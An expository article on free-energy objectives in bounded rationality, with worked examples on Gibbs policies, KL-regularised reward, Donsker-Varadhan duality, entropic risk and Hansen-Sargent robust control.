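# Free-energy objectives as models of bounded rationality, and the criticisms of the Free Energy Principle

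## Background: utility, deliberation and three meanings of free energy

A free-energy objective is a formula that scores a way of choosing by its average utility minus a penalty for departing from what the agent would have done without deliberating. Economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers use it to model agents that choose well but not perfectly because their time, memory or computing power is limited. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the same formula KL-regularised reward.

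The phrase "free energy" comes from nineteenth-century thermodynamics. It also appears in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's Free Energy Principle, a far broader claim that anything that persists behaves as though it were minimising a free energy. The free-energy objective used to model bounded rationality shares a vocabulary and some mathematics with the principle, but the two can be judged separately. Somebody can use the objective to describe a chess player without holding any view about what persisting things must do.

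### Expected utility and the trouble with computing it

The objective modifies an older rule, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average over its possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability given the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(outcome given a) × U(outcome)

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utilities are 5 for taking it and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but the walker should leave the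 umbrella at home, because the expected utilities would be 4 for taking it and 4.4 for leaving it. The right choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their ranking.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for maximising this average in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, an agent whose preferences over gambles are complete and transitive, and satisfy a continuity and an independence condition, ranks gambles by their expected utility under some utility function. The theorem does not address how the agent arrives at the ranking, and Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", saw this omission as the central problem.

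In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what a chooser needs under the classical model: knowledge of every alternative, knowledge of the consequences of each (or the ability to compute them), settled valuations of those consequences, and one consistent scale on which to compare them. In the 1930s he had watched two Milwaukee agencies argue over how to split a playground budget between maintenance and play supervision. According to the textbook, they should have balanced the marginal return on maintenance against the marginal return on supervision, but they couldn't because nobody had a measure of what extra money would produce in either area.

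Even when the rules are clear, there can be too many options to examine them all. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. For two such positions, he instead looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and stopped when the move held up against them. This required examining fewer than 100 lines of play. Simon called this way of choosing satisficing. The agent has an aspiration level, examines alternatives one after another and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

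The classical rule can be modified to maximise utility minus the cost of search. Simon disliked this modification because it requires the chooser to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation that was already too complicated. His central argument in 1955 was that organisms do not generally know those costs. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) adds that the modification leads to an infinite regress. An agent that maximises U − C, where U is utility and C is the cost of evaluation, has to solve a new and usually harder problem of perfect rationality, and the cost of solving that problem must be subtracted in turn.

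The free-energy objective is itself a utility minus a cost, so the regress applies to it too. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, answer that the agent never solves the trade-off but simply searches until its resources run out. In their example, an agent draws numbered balls from an urn with replacement, remembers the highest number so far and stops when time is up. After m draws, the chance of holding a ball from the top tenth is 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which rises from 10 per cent after one draw to about 52 per cent after seven and about 90 per cent after twenty-two, with each further draw adding less. The agent follows a fixed rule, but an observer who knows only m can predict only a probability distribution over its choices. To that observer, the interrupted planning appears "as if it were explicitly optimizing the free energy"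 (*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, 2014).

This is a fair way out of the regress, but the objective describes only the result of deliberation, whereas Simon wanted a theory of the process. It is an as-if model, to be judged by how well it describes choices, and using it does not imply that the agent performs the same computations.

### Policies, entropy and KL divergence

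The observer of the urn records a policy, which is a probability distribution over the available actions. If the walker takes the umbrella with probability p, the policy's expected utility is 5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p. This is a straight line in p that is highest at p = 1, where the walker always takes the umbrella. An expected-utility maximiser never gains by mixing actions, so for a mixed policy to be optimal here, the objective must be nonlinear in p.

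Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With natural logarithms, a 50/50 policy has entropy 0.693, a 90/10 policy 0.325, and a policy that always picks the same action 0. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, retell a counting argument for the entropy formula. If ten balls are dropped into two buckets, there are 252 ways to get an even split, 10 ways to get nine in the left bucket and one in the right, and one way to get all ten in the left. The logarithm of such a count, divided by the number of balls, tends to the entropy as the number of balls grows with the proportions fixed, so distributions with higher entropy can come about in more ways.

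The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. Here the reference distribution is the default policy p₀, the probabilities with which the agent would act before deliberating. Many authors call it the prior.

KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(a) log (p(a) / p₀(a))

Suppose the walker's default is 50/50 and deliberation moves it to 90/10 in favour of the umbrella. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.368. If the default is already 90/10, the divergence is zero, so by this measure acting on habit takes no deliberation. Moving the other way, from a 90/10 default to a 50/50 policy, gives 0.511, so the measure is asymmetric. If the default gives an action zero probability, any policy that uses that action has an infinite divergence. When the default gives all n actions equal probability, the divergence is log n − H(p), the entropy that deliberation has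 removed (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the walker).

### Three quantities with one name

Gottwald and Braun note that the quantities called free energy loosely share a form, an energy plus or minus a constant times an entropy. The original is the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, F = E − TS, where E is the system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. It gives the most work one can extract at constant temperature and volume. If all the molecules in a box move left, their motion can drive a turbine, but if the same kinetic energy were in random motion, not all of it could become work. TS is the part that is lost.

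Variational free energy belongs to statistics. In Bayesian inference one observes data x and wants the probabilities of some hidden cause z, the posterior. Computing it exactly means summing the joint probability p(x, z) over every possible cause, which is often too much work. The variational method instead adjusts a trial distribution q to make this quantity as small as possible:

F(q) = Σ q(z) log (q(z) / p(x, z)) = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(x)

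Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on −log p(x), which measures how improbable the data are under the model. Suppose the walker sees dark clouds, which appear half the time before rain and a quarter of the time before a dry day. The joint probabilities are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the posterior is 75/25 in favour of rain. A walker who ignores the clouds and stays at 60/40 has a free energy of 0.970. At the posterior, free energy reaches its minimum of −log 0.4 = 0.916, and the calculation involves no utility.

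The bounded-rational free energy is the objective itself:

F(p) = Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀)

The inverse temperature β sets how much weight utility gets relative to the penalty for departing from the default. With a 50/50 default and the original umbrella utilities, three policies score as follows.

| Policy | Expected utility | KL divergence | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
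| Stay at 50/50 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Take it 90% of the time | 4.9 | 0.368 | 4.53 | 4.86 |
| Always take it | 5.0 | 0.693 | 4.31 | 4.93 |

At β = 1, certainty takes more deliberation than it is worth, and the walker does better to stay a little undecided. At β = 10, certainty is the best of the three options. Multiplying every utility by ten would shift the ranking in the same way, although it would not change the ranking for a plain expected-utility maximiser.

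Side by side, the three differ in what stands in the place of energy and in which direction is good.

| Free energy | Formula | Part of energy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | E − TS | physical energy | lowest at equilibrium |
| Variational | average of −log p(x, z), minus H(q) | joint improbability of data and cause | minimise |
| Bounded-rational | average of U, minus (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀) | utility with its sign reversed | maximise |

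The signs cause a good deal of confusion. Physicists and statisticians minimise their free energies, while a decision-maker wants more utility, so Ortega and Braun call their version a "negative free energy difference". From here on, the free-energy objective has the same sign as utility, so larger values are better. If we reverse the sign and assume a default that gives every action the same probability, the objective becomes the average of −U minus (1/β) H(p), plus a constant. This has the form E − TS with 1/β as the temperature, which is why β is called the inverse temperature.

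Bounded-rational free energy is also exactly related to variational free energy. Replacing the joint probability in the variational formula with p₀(a) × exp(βU(a)) gives the bounded-rational free energy times −β, so minimising the variational form is equivalent to maximising the bounded-rational one. But the algebra doesn't show that facts about one apply to the other. As Gottwald and Braun point out, variational free energy in itself only measures how much a distribution differs from a reference function, and any biological content has to come from somewhere else.

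### An objective and a principle

Friston proposed the Free Energy Principle in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain, and he and others later extended it to everything that remains the kind of thing it is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a "thing" as internal states and a boundary, the Markov blanket, through which inside and outside affect each other. Given the state of the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. According to the principle, any such thing, including a rock, a tree or a society, will look to an outside observer as if it minimised the improbability of its own states, or the variational free energy that is an upper bound on this improbability. For organisms, the claim is that they maintain homeostasis, keeping quantities such as blood sugar within range, by minimising variational free energy through perception and action. Some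 advocates add that organisms must do this.

A modeller who uses the free-energy objective commits to much less than someone who accepts the Free Energy Principle. She picks an agent, specifies a utility function, a default policy and a value of β, and compares the choices the model predicts with the choices she observes. The model may fit a chess player and fail for a shopper, and neither result has any bearing on inanimate objects such as rocks. The principle covers everything that meets its definition of a thing. According to the encyclopedia's entry, the principle is mathematics and can no more be falsified by experiment than calculus can, and only the particular models that people build with it can be tested against data.

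Terminology does not reliably show whether an author means the free-energy objective or the Free Energy Principle. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) has a section titled "A free energy principle for bounded rationality", but the section is about the objective, for one decision-maker with one set of actions. The words "as if" don't distinguish the two either, since they appear in writing about both.

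Ortega and colleagues concede that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimises. The claim that an agent maximises a free energy therefore has very little content unless the modeller fixes the utilities and the default in advance. Suppose she does, and gives a chess player five seconds for one move and fifty for another. If β represents thinking time, a change in β alone must account for the whole change in the player's choices, and the modeller can find from the data that it does not.

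## The free-energy objective for a single decision

To run that test on the chess player, the modeller has to know which choice probabilities follow from a given β. A short formula gives these probabilities when an agent makes one choice from a finite list of actions. If an action has uncertain outcomes, its utility U(a) is its expected utility. As an example, suppose three actions have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the default policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and β is 2.

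The agent's policy p maximises

F(p) = Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p₀)

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, proposed this objective as a model of choice with limited resources. They developed it in a 2013 paper on thermodynamics and decision-making in the Proceedings of the Royal Society A, and Ortega and colleagues consolidated the theory in 2015. The mathematics has several earlier sources. Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, points to the economists Mattsson and Weibull, who found the same solution in a model where deciding carries an explicit disutility. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points to the control theorists Kappen and Todorov, who reached it independently of each other in the 2000s.

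### The Gibbs distribution and its value

A small increase in p(a) adds U(a) to the expected utility, per unit of probability, and adds log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + 1 to the divergence. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the increase has to come out of some other action. At the best policy no such transfer improves the score, so the net gain from extra probability must be the same number λ for every action:

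U(a) − (1/β) (log(p(a) / p₀(a)) + 1) = λ

Solving for p(a) gives p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) times a constant that all the actions share. The constant has to make the probabilities sum to one, so

p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) exp(βU(a))

This is the Gibbs distribution. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) gives the full derivation and proves that the solution is unique. The proof uses the strict convexity of the KL divergence, which means that a mixture of two different policies has a smaller divergence from the default than the two policies have on average. The mixture's expected utility equals the average of theirs. If two policies tied for the best score, their mixture would therefore score higher than both, which is impossible.

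In the example, the exponentials are e² = 7.389, e¹ = 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Expected utility is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 0.5 = 0.788, up from 0.5 under the default. The divergence is 0.266 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). At β = 2, each nat lowers the score by half a unit of utility, so the score is 0.7876 − 0.1331 = 0.6545.

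There is a quicker way to that last number. By the formula for p\*, log(p\*(a)/p₀(a)) equals βU(a) − log Z. Averaging over the policy gives the divergence, β × (expected utility) − log Z, and subtracting 1/β times this from the expected utility leaves

F(p\*) = (1/β) log Z

Here Z is 11.107/3 = 3.702, its logarithm is 1.309, and half of that is 0.6545 again. Ortega and Braun call this quantity the certainty equivalent. An agent with β = 2 would be indifferent between facing the three-way choice and receiving a utility of 0.6545 outright. Friedrich shows that the certainty equivalent lies between the expected utility of the default (0.5) and that of the Gibbs distribution (0.788), unless all the actions are equally good.

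An agent can choose with these probabilities without computing Z. Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent draws an action at random from the default policy and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U_max)), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The agent must know U_max, but not which action has that utility. The chance of drawing and then accepting an action is proportional to p₀(a) exp(βU(a)), as in the Gibbs distribution. In the example with β = 2, the agent always accepts the first action if drawn, accepts the second 37 per cent of the time and the third 14 per cent, and needs two draws on average.

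### From habit to maximisation

Changing β while leaving the utilities and the default alone gives the following.

| β | Probabilities of the three actions | Expected utility | KL divergence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.350, 0.333, 0.317 | 0.517 | 0.0008 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.654 |
| 10 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0.997 | 1.058 | 0.891 |

As β approaches 0, every factor exp(βU(a)) approaches 1, so the policy approaches the default and the value approaches the default's expected utility. For small β, the value is roughly that expected utility plus β/2 times the variance of utility under the default. The variance here is 1/6, so at β = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.5 + 0.0083 = 0.5083, which agrees with the table.

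For large β it helps to look at the odds between two actions:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp(β(U(a) − U(b)))

The first action is better than the second by 0.5, so the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 at β = 2 and 148 to 1 at β = 10. As β grows, any gap in utility eventually outweighs any finite odds in the default, and in the limit the agent always takes the best action. The value approaches the highest utility, but more slowly than the expected utility does. Always taking the best action scores U_max − (1/β) log(1/p₀(best)), and the Gibbs distribution can't score less than that. In the example, the value is therefore within 1.099/β of the highest utility, which is 0.11 at β = 10 and 0.011 at β = 100.

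The limit has two exceptions to plain maximisation. First, if several actions tie for best, the policy splits probability among them in proportion to their default probabilities. With utilities 1, 1 and 0 and default probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the policy tends to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Ortega and colleagues give an even split among the best actions as the limit, which is right only when the default gives those actions equal probability. Second, an action with a default probability of zero keeps a probability of zero for every β, even if it is the best action.

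### Shifting and stretching the utilities

Adding a constant c to every utility does not change the choice probabilities, because it multiplies each exponential and Z by the same factor, exp(βc), which cancels. Every policy's score rises by c. With utilities of 11, 10.5 and 10, the probabilities are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the value is 10.6545. Ortega and Braun's 2011 paper included among its starting assumptions that only differences in utility should matter.

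Multiplying the utilities, as in the umbrella example, changes the choice just as multiplying β does. Ortega and colleagues work out how to change β and the utilities together so that the probabilities and the value stay the same. If β doubles, each utility's distance from the value must halve. In the example, β = 4 with utilities of 0.827, 0.577 and 0.327 gives the original policy and the original value of 0.6545.

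The default can also stand in for utility. Ortega and Braun derived the KL term in 2011 by starting with an agent that maximises expected utility plus 1/β times entropy, then adding new utilities to the old ones. Apart from a constant, the agent then maximises the expected new utility minus 1/β times the KL divergence from its old policy. It needs only the old policy to account for the old utilities. If the agent in the example adopts 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 as its new default and faces the same utilities again at β = 2, its new probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A single decision at β = 4 from the uniform default would give the same result.

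This makes it hard to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour. At β = 2, an action that the agent takes unusually often may have a high utility, or it may have twice the default probability of the others, which has the same effect as an extra 0.35 of utility. The modeller can't distinguish these explanations using one set of choice probabilities, or tell large utilities from a large β, and so has to get at least two of the three quantities (utilities, default probabilities and β) from another source.

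### A ceiling instead of a penalty

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, start from a different description of the agent. It maximises plain expected utility but can only use policies whose divergence from the default is at most some number R:

maximise Σ p(a) U(a), subject to KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ R

If the ceiling R is 0.266 nats, the divergence of the Gibbs distribution at β = 2, then that distribution is the best policy under the ceiling. A better policy would have an expected utility above 0.788 with a divergence of at most 0.266 nats. It would therefore score above 0.6545 on the penalised objective, but no policy can score above that.

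In this form, the ceiling determines β. The Lagrange multiplier of the constraint is 1/β, the rate at which expected utility rises as the ceiling is raised. At R = 0.266 the rate is 0.5 per nat, so raising the ceiling by 0.01 nats increases expected utility by about 0.005. Friedrich proves that the divergence of the Gibbs distribution rises steadily with β, from 0 up to log(1/p₀(best)), which is log 3 = 1.099 in the example. Each ceiling between those two numbers therefore corresponds to exactly one β. A ceiling of 1.099 or more has no effect, because the agent can already take the best action every time. In *Choice at Finite Capacity*, Bhandari (2026) states the same correspondence but incorrectly has the divergence falling as β rises, whereas the table above shows it rising.

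One can also fix the expected utility and minimize the divergence, and the solution is again a Gibbs distribution. An agent could reach an expected utility of 0.788 by mixing only the first and third actions, but this policy has a divergence of about 0.58 nats, more than twice the minimum.

For one decision with fixed utilities, the ceiling and the penalty lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different choices when the stakes change. Suppose all three utilities become ten times larger. An agent with a ceiling of 0.266 nats chooses exactly as before, since the same policies are available and the same one is best, and the matching β drops from 2 to 0.2. An agent with a fixed β of 2 now takes the first action more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A modeller who thinks that people concentrate harder when more is at stake should fix β, and one who thinks they are already working at capacity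 should fix the ceiling.

### KL-regularised reward and distance from the best policy

Reinforcement-learning researchers write the objective as reward minus a weight times the divergence from a reference policy. Reward replaces utility, the reference policy replaces the default, and the weight is 1/β. The two formulas are otherwise identical, so they give every policy the same score.

The notation needs care because many authors, including Dymetman, use β for the weight, as does *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026). *GIFT* (2026) uses λ for the weight and 1/λ for the inverse temperature. Even the founding papers differ, with α as the weight in Ortega and Braun's 2011 paper and as the inverse temperature in the 2015 one. Using the example's 2 as a weight would give probabilities of 0.419, 0.326 and 0.254, which describe a much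 less decisive agent.

Another way to write the objective has no explicit utility in it at all. Rearranging the formula for the Gibbs distribution gives U(a) = (1/β) (log(p\*(a)/p₀(a)) + log Z). Putting this into F(p), the terms in log p₀(a) cancel, and what remains is

F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term is the best possible score and doesn't depend on p. The second is the shortfall, which is 1/β times the policy's divergence from the Gibbs distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form, with the shortfall on one side and the divergence on the other. The identity also gives a second proof that the Gibbs distribution is best. As Dymetman points out, this proof uses only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so it needs no calculus.

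Four policies at β = 2 show the identity at work.

| Policy | Expected utility | KL from the default | Score | KL to the Gibbs distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs: 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.788 | 0.266 | 0.654 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.486 | 0.632 | 0.045 |
| Default: 1/3 each | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.309 |
| Always the first action | 1.000 | 1.099 | 0.451 | 0.408 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the scores fall exactly as the divergences in the last column rise. At this β, always taking the best action scores worse than not deliberating at all.

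Maximising the free-energy objective, maximising KL-regularised reward and minimising KL(p ‖ p\*) are equivalent in the sense that they rank all policies in the same order, and so have the same solution. Minimising KL(p\* ‖ p) instead also gives the Gibbs distribution p\*, but it can rank the other policies differently.

The difference between two policies' scores depends only on their divergences from p\*, because log Z cancels. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by reward minus the KL penalty. The method with the higher score has come closer to the optimal policy, even if nobody can compute that policy.

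The ceiling form has the same solution as the penalised form but ranks other policies differently, which matters when the agent can't reach the Gibbs distribution. Suppose only the other three policies in the table are available. Under the penalised objective at β = 2, the agent chooses the policy with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the nearest of the three to the Gibbs distribution. Under the matching ceiling of 0.266 nats, both that policy and always taking the first action exceed the ceiling, so the agent has to stay with the default.

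## Donsker-Varadhan duality, risk and the imaginary adversary

The certainty equivalent (1/β) log Z is the logarithm of an average exponential, and it equals the best available trade-off between an average and a KL divergence. This equality holds well beyond finite lists of actions. Let P be any probability distribution, X any quantity whose value depends on chance, and E_P[X] the average of X under P. Then

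log E_P[exp X] = sup over Q of { E_Q[X] − KL(Q ‖ P) }

Here Q ranges over all probability distributions, and "sup" (supremum) means the highest value of the bracket, or the limit it approaches if there is no highest. This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) traces to a 1975 paper by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. If P is the default policy and X is βU, dividing the formula by β gives the certainty equivalent again.

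The proof extends the earlier identity for a policy's shortfall from finite lists to any distribution. Define Q\* by multiplying each outcome's probability under P by exp X and dividing by E_P[exp X], so that the result sums to one. Then X = log(Q\*/P) + log E_P[exp X] at every outcome. Averaging both sides under any Q, and writing log(Q\*/P) as log(Q/P) − log(Q/Q\*), gives

log E_P[exp X] = E_Q[X] − KL(Q ‖ P) + KL(Q ‖ Q\*)

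The last term is never negative and is zero only at Q\*, so the bracket in the formula is at most the left-hand side, with equality only at Q\*. *Information on trajectories* (Balsubramani, 2026) states the result in this exact form, including the last term.

The formula requires E_P[exp X] to be finite. This always holds with a finite list of actions, but can fail when utilities are unbounded. Suppose that utility under the default has an exponential distribution with mean 1. An agent that moves to an exponential distribution with mean m has a divergence of m − 1 − log m. At β = 1 its score is m minus this divergence, or 1 + log m, which grows without limit, so there is no best policy. At β = 0.5 the best mean is 2 and the value is 1.386. The same kind of failure undermines KL penalties when the errors in a reward measure have heavy tails. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* adds a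 second condition, that E_P[|X| exp X] is also finite, which ensures that Q\* attains the supremum.

The formula also runs in the other direction, with the divergence on the left and a search over functions on the right:

KL(Q ‖ P) = sup over X of { E_Q[X] − log E_P[exp X] }

The best X is log(Q/P), as *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (2011) shows, and adding a constant to it makes no difference. Betting provides a concrete example. A bookmaker offers double-or-nothing odds on rain and on a dry day, which are fair if each has probability 0.5. A bettor who believes that rain has probability 0.9 puts 90 per cent of her money on rain and the rest on a dry day, so her money is multiplied by 1.8 if it rains and by 0.2 if it doesn't. By her own probabilities, the expected logarithm of that multiplier is 0.368, which equals the walker's divergence of 90/10 from 50/50. No other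 split gives a higher expected logarithm. The divergence is therefore the most that the bettor can expect to gain, in log wealth, from knowing Q when the odds reflect P.

### How much a departure from the default can gain

Putting βU in place of X and dropping the gap term gives a ceiling on the expected utility of any policy Q:

E_Q[U] ≤ (1/β) (KL(Q ‖ P) + log E_P[exp(βU)])

This bound holds for every positive β, whatever the agent's own inverse temperature, so a modeller can try several values and keep the lowest result. For the three actions with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform default and a policy divergence of 0.266 nats, the upper bound on expected utility is 0.848 at β = 1, 0.788 at β = 2 and 0.828 at β = 4. The lowest of these can be achieved, because the Gibbs distribution at β = 2 has that divergence and that expected utility.

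A simpler version shows how the gain grows with the departure. Suppose that for some number v, log E_P[exp(λ(U − E_P[U]))] is at most vλ²/2 for every λ. Statisticians call such a quantity sub-Gaussian, and v works roughly like a variance. The ceiling then limits the gain over the default to KL/λ + vλ/2. The best choice of λ is √(2KL/v), which leaves

E_Q[U] − E_P[U] ≤ √(2v × KL(Q ‖ P))

For utilities between 0 and 1, v = 1/4 always works. In the example, the actual variance, 1/6, also works, and the bound at 0.266 nats is 0.298, close to the true maximum gain of 0.288. At 0.01 nats the bound is 0.058, and doubling the bound takes 0.04 nats. A small departure in the right direction therefore gains a lot relative to its divergence, and each further gain requires more divergence than the last.

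*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) applies the same argument to −U, which also limits how far the average can fall. The divergence limits how much a departure can change the average, but an agent that departs in the wrong direction can lose about as much as a well-informed one gains.

### Caution from a change of sign

Replacing X with −θU, where θ is positive, and multiplying through by −1/θ turns the maximum into a minimum:

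−(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θU)] = min over Q of { E_Q[U] + (1/θ) KL(Q ‖ P) }

P now stands for the agent's probabilities for events it does not control. An imaginary adversary chooses Q to lower the agent's expected utility, but incurs a penalty for departing from P. A larger θ reduces this penalty and makes the agent more cautious.

With θ = 1, a fair bet that yields utility 0 or 1 has a value of −log 0.684 = 0.38, where 0.684 is the average of exp(−U), (1 + 0.368)/2. This is well below the bet's expected utility of 0.5. The adversary puts probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73 on the bad outcome, which lowers expected utility to 0.269. Adding the penalty of 0.111 for distorting the probabilities gives 0.38 again. An adversary who put probability 0.9 on the bad outcome would lower expected utility to 0.1 but add a penalty of 0.368, for a higher total of 0.468.

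Substituting a negative β for −θ gives one formula for both caution and the certainty equivalent, (1/β) log E_P[exp(βU)]. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* describes how its value goes from the minimum of U, through the average, to the maximum as β rises.

| β | Value of the fair bet | Probability of winning under Q |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.069 | 0.00005 |
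| −1 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.99995 |

In the lower rows, Q makes sense as the policy of an agent that starts from a 50/50 habit and can choose whether to win or lose. For a coin that the agent can't influence, a positive β amounts to optimism about chance.

When the quantity is a cost to keep low, the cautious formula becomes (1/θ) log E_P[exp(θ × cost)], which finance and engineering call the entropic risk measure. It is monotone (higher costs in every outcome mean higher risk) and convex (a blend of two exposures is no riskier than the average of the two). Adding a sure amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk, but multiplying every cost by a constant does not generally multiply the risk by that constant. In terms of utility, at θ = 1, a fair bet on 10 or 11 is worth 10.38, close to its expected utility of 10.5, while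 a fair bet on 0 or 10 is worth only 0.69, about a seventh of its expected utility of 5.

*InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this caution in a simulated hydropower reservoir whose operator has an imperfect model of how much water will flow in. It uses the formula both to smooth the choice of how much water to release and to guard against errors in the inflow model. Over 3,000 simulated runs, the guarded policy's average cost was 4.6 per cent higher than the ordinary policy's, but its average cost over the worst tenth of runs was 11.2 per cent lower. When dry-season inflow was 40 per cent lower than the model assumed, the two policies' average costs were statistically indistinguishable, and the guarded policy kept its advantage in the worst tenth. The extra cost behaves like an insurance premium here, though the reservoir is synthetic and its units are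 arbitrary.

### Robust control and its axioms

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a theory of decision-making around this minimum. Their decision-maker, a central bank for instance, has one model of the economy and suspects that it is wrong in ways nobody can list. For each policy under consideration, the adversary picks the most damaging probabilities, net of the KL charge, and the bank chooses the policy that comes out best. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that two other descriptions lead to the same decisions. In one of them the bank trusts its model but is more averse to risk, and in the other it maximises expected utility under suitably slanted beliefs. The first equivalence is easy to check, since a higher value of −(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θU)] always means a higher average of −exp(−θU). (Economists usually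 write θ for the weight on the KL term, so a large θ in their papers means trust, the opposite of its meaning here.)

This protection is incomplete because the adversary cannot assign positive probability to an outcome that the model gives probability zero, since the KL penalty would be infinite. In the continuous-time models that Hansen and colleagues study, the adversary can alter the drift of the economy but not its volatility, so this kind of caution does not directly protect a bank that has misjudged volatility.

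Hansen and colleagues also study an adversary with a fixed budget of divergence instead of a charge. The two versions match for a single bet, as the ceiling and the penalty did for a single decision, and differ in the same way when the stakes change. With a budget of 0.111 nats, the adversary assigns the bad outcome a probability of 0.73 whether the prize is 1 or 10. With a charge at θ = 1, the larger prize raises that probability to 0.99995.

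In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent propose using detection error probabilities to guide the choice of θ. The worst-case model should be hard to tell from the original with the data available. For the coin that lands badly 73 per cent of the time, a statistician who sees ten tosses and picks the likelier model will mistake one coin for the other, fair or biased, about 22 per cent of the time. After a hundred tosses the error rate is around 1 per cent, so θ = 1 looks too cautious with that much data, though it looks sensible after ten tosses.

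Hansen and Sargent assumed the KL charge, which leaves open whether anything about an agent's choices would require it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterised a wider class in which the agent ranks an act f by

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

An act assigns a lottery with known odds to each state of the world, but the odds of the states are not given. The function c can be almost any convex penalty on the distribution p. If c is infinite everywhere except at one distribution, the agent maximises expected utility. If c is zero on a set of distributions and infinite outside it, the agent judges each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. Hansen and Sargent's "multiplier preferences" are the case where c is a multiple of the KL divergence.

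Two of the axioms behind these "variational preferences" are distinctive. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good acts be at least as good as either, so the agent never dislikes hedging between them. Weak certainty independence applies when two acts are each mixed, in the same proportion, with a lottery whose odds don't depend on the state. Replacing that lottery with another such lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which mixture the agent prefers. The remaining axioms, such as transitivity and continuity, are more routine.

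Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that adding Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle narrows this class to the KL case, provided at least three disjoint events matter to the agent. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them can't depend on those outcomes. With the other axioms, the principle implies that the agent ranks acts by the average of some function φ(u) under a single distribution q. Weak certainty independence implies that adding a constant to the utility in every state doesn't change the ranking. Only linear functions and negative exponentials, φ(u) = −exp(−θu), satisfy both conditions, and the Donsker-Varadhan formula turns an average of negative exponentials into a minimum with a KL penalty. This is a much better reason for using KL than mathematical convenience, because none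 of the axioms contains a logarithm or a divergence.

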